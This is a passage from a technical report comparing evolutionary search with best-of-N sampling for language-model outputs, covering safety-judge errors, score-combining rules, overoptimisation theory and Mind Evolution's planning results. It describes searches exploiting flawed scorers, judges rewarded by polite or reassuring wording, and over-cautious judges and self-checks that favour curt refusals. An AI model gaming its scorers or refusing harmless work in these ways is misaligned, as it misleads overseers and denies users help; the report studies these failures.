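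The overall agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge more often flags safe responses or misses unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a judge wrongly flagged 43 safe responses out of 500 and missed three unsafe ones. In all 43, the model had refused and then explained the danger, offered prevention advice or suggested a legitimate alternative. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found 112 false alarms and two misses in 855 responses by agents with memory. A search guided by either judge would tend to favor curt refusals over helpful ones.

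Other judges are too lenient. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared a judge with human experts on 270 responses and found that the judge missed 26 harmful ones. The paper's other figures imply that about 196 responses were harmful, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% because it divides by all 270 responses. In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test on human rights, the judge Fanar under one prompt missed violations about 14 times as often as it raised false alarms. Another judge's built-in safety filter blocked it from assessing some cases, especially those with violations. A search needs a rule, set in advance, for candidates that have no score, and treating them as safe would be a bad choice.

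Raw agreement also looks impressive when nearly every label is the same. If two judges each call 90% of candidates safe at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For English answers to the requests about violence and similar subjects, the six judges used by Vishnubhotla and colleagues agreed on safety 92% of the time, with an alpha of 0.60. For answers that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions about people, they agreed 74% of the time, but alpha was −0.04. Alpha can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, but the judges also applied different standards of what counts as safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated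 most of these answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice at all.

A mutation in an evolutionary search often just rewords a candidate, so if the safety judge is sensitive to wording, the search can raise its safety score without making any answer safer. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had a model reword each advice or decision answer in ten ways while keeping its facts and overall assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts on different versions of the same answer matched only 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. Gemini also rated one Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, but rated the English original safe even though it lacked the same warnings. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites earlier research in which judges gave more weight to politeness, completeness and formatting than to accuracy or safety.

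On some material, though, judges agree with human raters about as often as the raters agree with each other. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), a judge agreed with the majority of three human experts on the safety of 90% of responses, while pairs of experts agreed on only 82%. This comparison favors the judge because a majority vote removes some of the experts' individual errors. *Chain of Risk* (2026) instead compared judges with individual people on 80 examples. When rating the severity of harm in a model's reasoning, judges and people gave the same score 84.7% of the time, compared with 80.9% for pairs of people. Neither study shows that a judge stays reliable once a search starts selecting outputs that the judge scores highly.

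A judge also needs to see the relevant evidence. When Mohammadi gave a 14-billion-parameter model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, it flagged 33% of the correct runs. A refund without an eligibility check can produce the same reply as a proper refund, and on faults of this kind the judge did no better than chance. When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and flagged none of the correct runs, but it still missed most of the promises the agent invented. A smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 99% of all faults, but it also flagged all 100 correct runs.

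Adding more judges doesn't necessarily help. Taking the majority of three verdicts from the 14-billion-parameter model brought no measurable gain. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three different judges all agreed on only about 22% of responses across a mixed set of benchmarks. Dividing the work is more promising. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a checker for violations that show up directly in a tool call or its effects, and a judge only for those that require interpreting the request or the action.

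### Written feedback

The program can use a score of 0.7 to rank a candidate, but the score doesn't show how to improve it. A comment such as "the plan visits the same restaurant twice" identifies the mistake, and it may also reveal a rule that the original prompt left out. Written feedback therefore adds information to the search, separately from any benefit of selection.

Lee and colleagues tested Mind Evolution on 180 TravelPlanner problems, with and without the checker's comments in the prompts. It solved 76.1% of the problems without the comments and 91.1% with them, a difference of 27 problems. Both versions used scores to select parents, so the comments account for the gain.

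In an example from Jiang and colleagues, a user requested a three-day trip for at most $1,200, and the checker reported that the agent had not compared the plan's total cost with the budget. The next version of the agent's instructions required it to add up the costs and reject any plan over $1,200, and the resulting plan met every constraint. Across all 180 TravelPlanner requests, the search raised the Gemma-based agent's average task score by 0.096 with the checker's comments and by 0.047 without them. The average safety risk, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.096 with the comments and by 0.079 without them.

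Feedback about safety needs more care because quoting an attack can put it back into a prompt. Jiang and colleagues describe where and how untrusted text influenced the agent without reproducing the attack. They give this feedback only to the model that writes the new instructions.

A comment such as "do not modify protected files" is also a safety instruction. If the evolutionary search receives that comment and best-of-N doesn't, the comparison can't show whether evolution made the output safer. The best-of-N prompt should at least include the same rules. A stronger test would also include the comments on earlier failures, although best-of-N would then become a form of revision.

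### Combining two objectives

Suppose every candidate $c$ has a task score $t(c)$ and a safety score $s(c)$, both from 0 to 1, with higher being better. Here are four candidates:

| Candidate | Task | Safety | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.650 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.750 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.650 |

The simplest way to combine the scores is a weighted sum, also called scalarisation:

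$$U(c) = w\,t(c) + (1-w)\,s(c)$$

With equal weights ($w = 0.5$), B wins. A wins if the task's weight is above about 0.67, and C wins if it is below about 0.43. A weighted sum lets task success make up for poor safety. For example, a candidate with a perfect task score and a safety score of 0.55 would beat B under equal weights. The result also depends on the scales of the scores. If the task score ran from 0 to 100 and safety from 0 to 1, the candidate with the best task score would almost always win under equal weights.

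Wan and colleagues express their goal as task reward minus side effects:

$$\max_a\,[\,r(a)-e(a)\,]$$

Here $r(a)$ is the contribution of action $a$ to the task and $e(a)$ measures its side effects. If we define side effects as the shortfall in safety, so that $e = 1-s$, the expression becomes $t+s-1$. This ranks candidates in the same order as equal weights do, so B again ranks first. Multiplying $e$ by a penalty factor $\lambda$ would adjust how much safety counts. Without this factor, the trade-off depends on the units used to measure $r$ and $e$.

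A constraint treats safety as pass or fail:

$$\max_c\, t(c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(c) \ge s_{\min}$$

With a safety floor of 0.9, only C passes, so it wins despite having the lowest task score. With a floor of 0.75, B and C both pass, and B wins on task score. A high task score can no longer make up for a safety failure, but a candidate just below the floor counts as a complete failure. If the judge's scores are noisy, the difference between 0.89 and 0.91 may be due to chance.

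Lexicographic order compares candidates on one objective and uses the next only to break ties. Candidate A ranks first if task success is compared first, and C ranks first if safety is. Exact ties are rare when scores have several decimal places, so the second objective may almost never affect the ranking. Rounding the scores or treating small differences as ties can give it more influence.

Pareto dominance avoids setting an exchange rate. Candidate $a$ dominates candidate $b$ if

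$$t(a)\ge t(b), \quad s(a)\ge s(b),$$

and at least one of the two inequalities is strict. B dominates D because it scores higher on both objectives. A, B and C don't dominate one another, since each is better than the others in some respect. The rule eliminates D but doesn't choose a winner, so someone still has to decide how much safety is worth. Jiang and colleagues put off that decision by keeping the non-dominated candidates in an archive during the search.

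Keeping them can preserve candidates that would never win under a weighted sum. If B had never appeared, no candidate would dominate D. But D would beat A only if the task's weight were below 0.5, and beat C only if it were above about 0.71, so D couldn't win at any weight. With a safety floor of 0.6, D would win.

The choice of weights also matters. In a weighted-sum search that Jiang and colleagues ran on TravelPlanner, raising the safety weight from one-third to one-half lowered the average risk from 0.207 to 0.142 and the average task score from 0.792 to 0.742.

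### When no candidate is safe enough

If the floor in the example were 0.97, all four candidates would fail. The program could then continue the search, ask a person, refuse the request, stop the agent or return the initial output. Continuing the search takes more compute and makes it more likely that a faulty scorer will pass an unsafe candidate.

Wan and colleagues let the judge reject every proposed action and halt the agent if all of them are significantly unsafe. For tweets, they prompt the judge to choose the safest candidate and forbid it to choose "None" or an apology, so it selects the least toxic tweet even if all of them are bad.

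Jiang and colleagues instead use the initial run as the fallback. A later candidate must match or beat it on both task success and safety. The program ranks the candidates that pass by the quality of the agent's procedure, then safety, then task success. In one experiment, it returned the initial run for 79 of 180 requests, because no new candidate passed or none that passed ranked higher. This rule prevents the measured scores from getting worse, but it doesn't make the output safe. The program could still return an initial run that scored 0.3 for safety. With an absolute safety floor, it would have to refuse or stop when the initial run was also too dangerous.

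A candidate that refuses every task would score about 0 for task success and 1 for safety, so it would look very successful to someone who checked only the safety score. Only a perfectly safe candidate with a higher task score can dominate it, and under safety-first order it ranks above every candidate with a safety score below 1. With equal weights, it scores 0.5 and ranks below all four candidates in the example.

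In one baseline that Wan and colleagues tested, GPT-4 checked its own proposed actions and tried again if it judged them unsafe. The share of runs with unsafe behavior fell from 22.2% to 7.0%, but the average helpfulness score also fell, from 7.57 to 4.17 out of 10. Well-justified refusals can earn high helpfulness scores, so the score doesn't only measure how much of the task the agent completed. To counter excessive caution, *Learning When to Act or Refuse* instructs its judge to penalize refusals of harmless requests and to prefer helpful completion in borderline cases. Reporting task completion, violations and refusals separately would make the trade-off between safety and helpfulness easier to see.

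### Three jobs for a scorer

Researchers can use a scorer to select parents during the search, choose the final output, and measure the result they report. Using the same scorer for all three is reasonable if it defines success exactly, as the TravelPlanner checker does. If the scorer is imperfect, the reported result will usually overstate the output's quality.

Random error alone can inflate the score of the selected candidate. Suppose 20 candidates all have a true safety of 0.60, and the scorer adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest of the 20 scores will average about 0.79. If that score is reported, the chosen candidate will seem much safer than a single sample, although every candidate is equally safe. A second scorer with independent errors would give the chosen candidate 0.60 on average.

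Evolutionary search can amplify a judge's consistent errors. If a judge mistakes polite wording for safety, the search selects polite candidates as parents, and their children inherit the wording. Scoring the final output again with the same judge would repeat the mistake, and a different judge might share it. The report later covers recorded cases of searches exploiting their scorers.

Wan and colleagues use some scorers for more than one purpose. For tweets, Perspective provides both the fitness score and the reported measure of toxicity, while GPT-4o chooses the final tweet. For agent actions, GPT-4o scores the candidates and chooses among them, and GPT-4 measures how often unsafe behavior occurs. GPT-4o picked the correct action in 92.5% of their validation cases, but that test doesn't measure its accuracy on candidates that a search has already selected for high GPT-4o scores.

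Jiang and colleagues tested for inflated scores by rescoring their results with an evaluator whose feedback the search had never received. Selecting with this evaluator led to the same final choice for 85.6% of requests. The average gain in task score fell from 0.096 to 0.088, and the average reduction in risk fell from 0.096 to 0.087, so about nine-tenths of each improvement remained. However, the second evaluator used the same broad definitions of task success and safety, so it would probably miss any kind of harm that those definitions leave out.

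## Theory: when search should beat plain sampling

If the scorer never makes a mistake, best-of-N succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single draw is correct. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, use a simpler bound, in which $(1/p)\log(1/\varepsilon)$ draws are enough to keep the probability of failure below $\varepsilon$. A 95% chance of success takes about 300 draws when $p$ is 1% and about 30,000 when $p$ is 0.01%.

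An evolutionary search can get by with far fewer calls if merging candidates works better than drawing new ones.

### What a merge can add

Suppose a trip plan has two independent halves and the model gets each right with probability 0.1. A whole plan is then right with probability 0.01. At least one of 20 samples has a good first half with probability $1-0.9^{20}\approx 0.88$, and the same goes for the second half. The pool therefore contains both good halves with probability $0.88^2\approx 0.77$. If a 21st call merges them perfectly, the search succeeds with that same probability. Plain sampling with all 21 calls succeeds with probability $1-0.99^{21}\approx 0.19$, and would need about 147 calls to reach 0.77.

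The gap widens if the plan has more parts, each still right with probability 0.1, and the merge can draw on one parent per part:

| Parts | One sample | 21 plain samples | 20 samples and a perfect merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 | 0.52 |

Real merges can fail, so let $r$ be the probability that the merged plan is right when both good halves are in the pool. If only the merged plan counts, the search succeeds with probability $0.77r$. When $r$ is about 0.25, this equals 0.19, the same success probability as 21 plain samples.

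That test is stricter than most searches need to pass, because they also keep their earlier candidates. At least one of the first 20 samples is right with probability 0.18, whether the last call is a merge or a fresh sample. When all 20 are wrong, a fresh sample would succeed 1% of the time. Both good halves are available in about 72% of those cases, so a merge that succeeds with probability $r$ when it has both halves breaks even at $0.72r=0.01$, or $r\approx 0.014$. On a hard task, even a merge that usually fails can be a better use of one call than another sample.

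### What the scorer has to reveal

The calculation assumes that the parts are separable, that the scorer identifies the good ones, and that the merge preserves them.

Suppose the checker only passes or fails whole plans. All failed plans then get the same score, so the program has to pick parents at random. If it joins the first half of one random sample to the second half of another, the child is right with probability $0.1\times 0.1=0.01$. That is no better than a fresh sample, even though the merge copied both halves perfectly.

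If the checker instead gives partial credit, with half a point for each good half, the program can pick two half-right plans. On average, 20 samples contain 3.6 of these. The score doesn't show which half of each plan is good, so joining the first half of one to the second half of the other works a quarter of the time, because each parent has a one-in-two chance of contributing its good half. If the checker also identifies the faulty half, the program can select the good halves without guessing.

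Xu and colleagues choose parents with this in mind. Their program has the model break the problem into sub-goals, each with its own check. It scores a pair of parents by taking the better of their two scores on each sub-goal. Two plans that are good in different halves therefore score higher as a pair than two plans that are good in the same half, even if all the plans are equally good individually.

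### When the advantage disappears

Interacting parts reduce $r$. One plan's first half may end in Beijing while the other's second half starts in Shanghai, or two good halves may together exceed the budget. A model can rewrite the combined plan to fix this, but the rewrite may lose what made the halves good.

Losing variety does similar damage. If selection has filled the 20 places with copies of five distinct plans, the probability that both good halves are present is $(1-0.9^5)^2\approx 0.17$, instead of 0.77. Even a perfect merge would then do worse than 21 plain samples, unless one of the discarded plans was already right and the program had saved it.

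Crossover is most useful when the model often gets the parts right but seldom the whole. On easier tasks, plain sampling is enough. If one sample is right 30% of the time, ten samples will include a correct one 97% of the time, and they can all run at once. On very hard tasks, both methods nearly always fail. If each half is right only once in 1,000 attempts, a pool of 20 contains both good halves with probability 0.0004, though merging would still beat plain sampling in relative terms.

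### Variety and drift in general

In *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study how a search should divide a fixed budget between fresh samples, mutations and merges. They treat each as a random operator that uses its own amount of the budget, and ask how good the best candidate can be on average when the budget runs out.

One of their results concerns variety. The search has to learn a hidden string of $n$ bits from equations, each of which gives the parity (odd or even) of the number of 1s in some set of positions. A fresh sample is a random equation, and a merge adds two equations together. If the search can store only $w$ equations at a time, the number of queries it needs grows as

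$$\Theta(w+2^{n-w})$$

where $\Theta$ means "in proportion to, up to constant factors". For a string of 20 bits, the expression is 21 with room for 20 equations, 1,034 with room for ten and 32,773 with room for five. These are growth rates, not exact counts of queries. Duplicates are useless here, since adding an equation to itself yields only $0=0$. The lower bound holds for every possible strategy in this model, so clever selection can't get around it. However, parity is an unusually unforgiving puzzle, and a search for travel plans may need far less variety.

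Their other main calculation concerns how quality changes from parent to child. Let $x$ be a candidate's quality, which for fresh samples follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Mutation turns $x$ into $\mu x+\sigma Z$, where $Z$ is fresh noise from the same distribution. If $\mu$ is below 1, a good parent's child tends to fall back towards the average. If $\mu$ equals 1, the child is as good as its parent on average, and if $\mu$ is above 1, it tends to be better. A merge works the same way, with the sum of the weights on its two parents in place of $\mu$.

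With plain sampling, the best quality after $n$ calls grows slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The best of 100 draws averages about 2.5, and the best of 10,000 only about 3.9. When children fall back towards the average, evolution can at most multiply this slow growth by a constant, $\sigma/(1-\mu)$. For example, $\mu=0.8$ and $\sigma=0.4$ eventually double it. If $\sigma$ were 0.1 instead, the multiplier would be below 1, and drawing fresh samples would work better. When children match their parents on average, the best quality can grow in proportion to the number of calls, and when they tend to improve on their parents, it can grow exponentially.

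No real score grows exponentially for long. A travel plan, for example, can't do better than satisfy every constraint. But the model gives researchers something to measure, which is whether the children of good parents keep their parents' quality. The free rewriting that Chong and colleagues tested seems to have lost much of that quality.

Brandenberger and colleagues also construct a problem on which a search fails to get near the optimum if it uses any of the three operators too little. This shows that such problems exist, but not that planning or coding problems are among them.

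### Reaching outputs the model rarely writes

Crossover might also produce outputs that plain sampling almost never produces. Suppose a model writes travel itineraries that are either entirely in Tokyo or entirely in Kyoto, with equal probability. Plain sampling never gives an itinerary with both cities, but joining the first half of one random sample to the second half of another does so half the time.

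Xu and colleagues measure this with surprisal, the negative logarithm of an output's probability under the model. Let $V$ be the first part of an output and $U$ the rest. Splicing parts from two independent outputs raises the average surprisal by at least the mutual information $I(V;U)$, a measure of how much one part reveals about the other. In the earlier example the halves were independent, so the mutual information was zero, random splices were just like fresh samples, and all the gain came from selection. When the halves depend on each other, splicing produces new combinations, but many of them won't make sense because of that dependence.

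Xu and colleagues then argue that ordinary outputs stay within a narrow range of surprisal and that splicing can escape it. They call this an intuition and "not a formal theory". Their guarantee requires the number of splices to grow with the text's length and every segment to come from a different output, so it doesn't generally cover a single splice in a long answer. It also covers only direct splicing, whereas most current searches prompt a model to write the child. The researchers point out that an improbable output isn't necessarily good.

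### Scorers that pass wrong answers

Now suppose that 5% of samples are right and the checker passes all of them, but also passes 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 samples, 50 right answers and about 47.5 wrong ones pass. The share of passing answers that are right is

$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}=\frac{0.05}{0.05+0.95\times0.05}\approx 0.51$$

where $f$ is the false-pass rate. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that something passes, but a passing answer is still right only 51% of the time. To reach 90%, the false-pass rate would have to fall to about 0.6%. A weaker model has a lower ceiling with the same checker: if only 1% of its samples are right, just 17% of its passing answers are.

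Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in code. They accepted programs that passed the standard unit tests of two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, and then ran much more thorough tests on them. One function that should have picked out the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into integers, but it passed because the standard tests contained only integers. Weaker models wrote more programs that passed the standard tests but were wrong. For some models, the share of passing programs that were correct was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so no number of samples would have let them match it.

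Extra attempts can even do harm. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests, and ignored the compute used for sampling. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models compared. Models solve easy problems within a few attempts. The remaining problems are harder, and a program that passes on one of them is more likely to be wrong. The effect varied a lot between models, and with low penalties some of them benefited from many more attempts.

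Something similar happens in mathematics. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic and manual marking. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples under both methods, but the gap between them persisted.

Breeding from false passes may lower the share of correct answers further, because children can inherit the fault that the checker misses. Suppose, with invented figures, that 80% of a false pass's children inherit its fault, while 40% of a correct answer's children inherit its correctness. Among the children that inherit either trait, the share of correct answers falls from 51% to 34% after one generation and 21% after two. If correctness were the easier trait to inherit, the share would rise instead. But a rewrite can often spoil a correct answer, for example by getting one price in a budget wrong, and it rarely removes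 a reassuring tone.

Hanneke and colleagues ask when a scorer can learn to recognise good answers using only labelled examples. They assume that every answer is either good or bad and that the true rule for telling them apart belongs to a known class of possible rules. Learning is possible exactly when the class has a finite "alignment dimension", which is the largest number of answer pairs for which the class allows every combination of winners, so that labels for some of the pairs reveal nothing about the others.

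### How far best-of-N can move from the model

Best-of-N favors high-scoring outputs, so its outputs follow a different distribution from the model's own. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely best-of-N is than the model to return the output it returns. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the bound

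$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_N\,\|\,\pi)\le \log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

where $\pi$ is the model's distribution and $\pi_N$ is the distribution of best-of-N. To see where this comes from, rank the model's outputs by score on a scale $u$ from 0 to 1, and assume there are no ties. Best-of-N returns an output of rank $u$ with $Nu^{N-1}$ times the model's own probability, and averaging the logarithm of that factor gives the right-hand side. The bound is 1.40 for $N=10$, 3.62 for $N=100$ and 5.91 for $N=1{,}000$, so each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3.

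The true divergence can be much smaller than the formula gives when there are ties or few possible outputs. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) found the formula accurate when $N$ was far below the number of possible outputs. For larger $N$, the true divergence levelled off while the formula's value kept growing. If a model can write only ten answers, all equally likely, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 10\approx 2.3$.

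The factor $Nu^{N-1}$ is never larger than $N$, so best-of-N makes no output more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the model. This limits the damage from a bad scorer. If a fault in the scorer gives one output in 10,000 an undeserved high score, best-of-100 returns such an output at most about 1% of the time.

### Overoptimisation and the best choice of N

The protection weakens as $N$ grows. Suppose 1% of the model's outputs are bad but get the highest scores. Best-of-N returns a bad output whenever it draws one, so the success formula gives the probability of failure, which is about 10% for $N=10$ and 63% for $N=100$. Researchers use the term overoptimisation when the measured score rises while true quality falls.

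Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, work out how well best-of-N can do despite it. They measure quality by win rate, the probability that the returned answer is truly better than another sample from the model, with ties counting as half. Let $\varepsilon$ be how often the scorer and the truth disagree about a pair of the model's outputs, and let $\pi^*$ be some better model. Ignoring constant factors, best-of-N's win rate falls short of the better model's by at most

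$$N\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi), \qquad M=\frac{N}{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$$

The left-hand term is the loss from scorer errors, and it grows with $N$. The right-hand term sums, over all outputs, any amount by which $\pi^*$'s probability exceeds $M$ times the model's. It shrinks as $N$ grows, because more samples give best-of-N a better chance of finding an output that $\pi^*$ would produce. With the best choice of $N$, no other way of choosing among independent samples can guarantee a much better result. In practice, though, users have to find that $N$ without knowing $\varepsilon$.

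According to Sriraman and Block, however, earlier work by Huang and colleagues (2025) showed that best-of-N is not optimal for the average true reward, and that penalising outputs the model rarely writes can do better. Much of the difference between the two conclusions comes from rare outputs with extreme rewards, which can change an average a great deal but barely affect the win rate. For safety, the average seems more relevant, because a win rate counts a catastrophic action as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly clumsy sentence.

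As a simple remedy, Sriraman and Block also propose returning a random choice from the top $1/M$ of the samples instead of the highest scorer. With $M=10$ and 1,000 samples, the program picks one of the top 100. In the example above, about a tenth of those would be bad, and that share would stay roughly the same with a million samples. Drawing more samples no longer makes the result worse, but it soon stops making it better, and someone still has to choose $M$.

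### What carries over to evolutionary search

All the results on best-of-N assume independent draws from one distribution. They apply to a search's initial population but not to the children, which come from prompts that contain earlier outputs.

With this change, an output can become more than $N$ times likelier, as the two-halves example shows. Best-of-21 can raise the probability of a right plan from 0.01 to at most 0.21, but the search with a perfect merge reached 0.77. With five parts, the search raised the probability from 0.00001 to 0.52, a factor of about 52,000, still with 21 calls. The KL bound fails for the same reason.

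A search can amplify a scorer's faults just as strongly. Suppose a judge gives extra credit for each of five kinds of empty reassurance, and each kind appears in a tenth of samples. Best-of-21 would return an answer with all five at most 0.02% of the time, while a search could assemble one in more than half its runs. Real searches have also exploited flaws in their scores. So a scorer that is accurate on the model's ordinary outputs, and safe enough for best-of-N, may not be safe for an evolutionary search with the same number of calls.

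The optimality result doesn't carry over to evolutionary search either, because it compares best-of-N only with other ways of choosing among independent samples. Sriraman and Block leave adaptive sampling as an open question, so their result is no evidence that evolutionary search wastes calls. Their remedy resembles softmax selection at a moderate temperature, since both avoid always taking the top scorer, but the proof doesn't cover repeated selection over several generations.

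The false-pass formula holds for any group of candidates, provided that $p$ and $f$ describe that group. In plain sampling both stay fixed, which is why 51% was a ceiling. Evolution can change both. If it raises the share of right answers from 5% to 30% and the checker still passes 5% of the wrong ones, 90% of passing answers are right. If the false-pass rate also rises above about 41%, passing answers are less reliable than under plain sampling. Researchers can't tell these cases apart by measuring the checker on the initial population. They have to check a sample of the later generations by some other means, such as more thorough tests or human review.

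## Experiments on task success in planning and reasoning

Travel planning suits evolutionary search because a model often gets the hotel or the flights right but rarely the whole plan, and a short program can count the mistakes. Lee and colleagues tested Mind Evolution on tasks of this kind in January 2025. This seems to have been the first large test of evolutionary search on answers in ordinary language.

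### Mind Evolution's tasks and results

The TravelPlanner benchmark has 180 validation problems and 1,000 test problems. In each, the model receives a traveller's request and a list of flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, and must write a plan for three, five or seven days. A plan succeeds only if it meets the stated budget and all stated preferences, such as a hotel that allows parties, and follows every unstated common-sense rule, such as never visiting the same restaurant twice.

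Trip Planning and Meeting Planning come from another benchmark, Natural Plan. In Trip Planning, the model puts 3 to 10 cities in an order that allows direct flights between them and gives each stay the right length and dates. In Meeting Planning, it schedules meetings with up to ten friends around San Francisco, each of whom is in one place for a limited time. Lee and colleagues left out Natural Plan's calendar task because a program can solve it by trying every option. They added StegPoet, their hidden-message task.

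Every method in the main comparison used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model that Google has since replaced. The baselines were a single answer, best-of-N with up to 800 samples, and revision with the same critic, author and checker comments as Mind Evolution. These are the success rates on the validation problems:

| Task | Problems | Single answer | Best-of-N | Revision | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
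| TravelPlanner | 180 | 5.6% | 55.6% | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| Trip Planning | 320 | 20.6% | 77.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% |
| Meeting Planning | 500 | 20.8% | 69.4% | 62.0% | 85.0% |
| StegPoet | 101 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 19.8% | 46.5% |

Lee and colleagues used validation problems to develop their prompts, which could have inflated these figures. But Mind Evolution did nearly as well on the separate test problems, scoring 95.2%, 94.1%, 83.8% and 43.3%.

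OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model of the time, solved 11.7% of TravelPlanner problems with one answer per problem. It cost $0.60 per problem, about twice as much as Mind Evolution with the cheaper model.

The second stage, in which the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro worked on the unsolved problems, raised success on the validation problems to 100% on TravelPlanner and Trip Planning, 98.4% on Meeting Planning and 87.1% on StegPoet. The only comparable TravelPlanner result the researchers knew of was 98.9%, from a system in which GPT-4 translated each request into a formal problem for a solver. The second stage adds a stronger model and a second budget, which none of the baselines had, so only the results with Flash alone are useful for comparing the methods.

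Flash's single answers solved 5.6% of TravelPlanner problems. If each sample had that chance of success on every problem, best-of-N's 800 samples would solve practically all of them. Best-of-N failed 80 problems. These are therefore mostly problems for which Flash almost never writes a valid plan. Mind Evolution failed only eight problems, so it solved at least 72 of those 80.

### How much of the gain comes from the search

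Lee and colleagues suspected that best-of-N did badly on TravelPlanner because it never learned the unstated rules. They also ran an ablation, adding the parts of Mind Evolution one at a time. Converted into numbers of problems, it gives a rough idea of how much the extra information was worth:

| Version | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, for comparison | 100 | 55.6% |
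| Search with scores only | 83 | 46.1% |
| Critic added | 128 | 71.1% |
| Task-specific hints added | 137 | 76.1% |
| Checker's comments added | 164 | 91.1% |
| Island reset by the model added | 172 | 95.6% |

The stripped-down search still had a population, islands and selection by score, but it solved 17 fewer problems than best-of-N. Showing the model earlier plans without explaining their faults seems to have been worse than having it start from scratch.

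Adding the critic produced the largest gain, 45 more problems solved. With the critic but not yet hints or comments, the search solved 28 more problems than best-of-N. That margin is probably the fairest estimate of what the search contributed on TravelPlanner, if we count the critic as part of the search.

The hints are advice such as choosing the cheapest suitable hotel in each city and spending fewer days in expensive places. Lee and colleagues based them on what they found in the validation problems. They put the hints in the critic's instructions, so best-of-N presumably did not receive them. Together, the hints and comments added 36 solved problems, half of Mind Evolution's lead of 72 over best-of-N. This split is approximate, because the comments might have added more or fewer solved problems if Lee and colleagues had introduced them earlier.

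Revision with comments on which rules a plan had broken solved 149 TravelPlanner problems, 12 more than the search without the comments. On this benchmark, the comments therefore helped more than having a population did.

Trip Planning is a better test of the search itself because each problem includes all of its rules. The comments can still point out mistakes, but they don't add any rule that best-of-N lacked. Mind Evolution solved 61 more problems than best-of-N, while revision solved slightly fewer. One problem was to plan a 16-day trip through five cities, with a show in Madrid from day 3 to day 7 and a wedding in Santorini between days 7 and 12. Best-of-N's plan gave Madrid seven days instead of five and Riga one instead of three. Revision's plan missed the show, and Mind Evolution's plan got every date right.

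Mind Evolution's relative advantage on Trip Planning appeared to grow with the number of cities, as one would expect if merging helps most when a plan has many parts. On TravelPlanner, best-of-N also got worse as trips got longer, while neither Mind Evolution nor revision showed a clear decline. Since revision doesn't merge plans, the comments may be enough to explain the pattern there.

Mind Evolution and revision used the same kind of comments, and Mind Evolution scored 13 to 27 percentage points higher on all four tasks. But revision had only ten starting points, with up to 80 turns on each, while Mind Evolution could run 200 conversations of four turns. Lee and colleagues did not report a test of 200 separate four-turn revisions, which would have allowed the same 800 candidates and shown what selecting and merging parents adds.

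The island test comes closest to isolating one part of the evolutionary design. But if we treat its two runs as independent, the gap between them of about four problems in 40 is little more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

Success also depended on the model. With the same prompts, GPT-4o-mini reached 79.4% on TravelPlanner, where its single answers solved no problems, and 86.4% on Meeting Planning. On Trip Planning it reached only 48.1%, half of Flash's rate, but its single answers were also about half as successful as Flash's, at 9.1%. Lee and colleagues gave no best-of-N results for GPT-4o-mini, so it isn't clear whether the search was less useful with this model or just started from weaker answers.

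### What an exact checker leaves out

The gap between methods was widest on StegPoet. Best-of-N solved one of the 101 problems at an average cost of $0.19 per problem, revision solved 20 at $3.20, and Mind Evolution solved 47 at $0.33. The checker gives the search detailed feedback by marking the code words in the text, pointing out the first error and listing the numbers that still lack a code word. Its score depends mainly on how far the hidden message runs before the first mistake, so a poem that encodes nine numbers correctly scores higher than one that encodes three, and the next generation can build on the better poem.

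The checker tests only for the hidden message, not for the quality of the writing. One poem it passed, about the fun of walking, keeps repeating "I like to walk". A valid travel plan can likewise be dull or exhausting. These experiments are good evidence that a search can satisfy an exact test that takes little compute, but they don't show whether the search improves anything the test doesn't measure.

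In TravelPlanner's test set, the traveller's constraints appear only in the text of the request, so Lee and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash extract them several times for the exact checker and took a majority vote. This method made no errors on the validation problems, which come with the constraints in structured form. A new kind of request would have no such list to check the extraction against. Lee and colleagues name the need for a checking program as their main limitation and leave scoring by language models to future work.

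### Scoring with a language model

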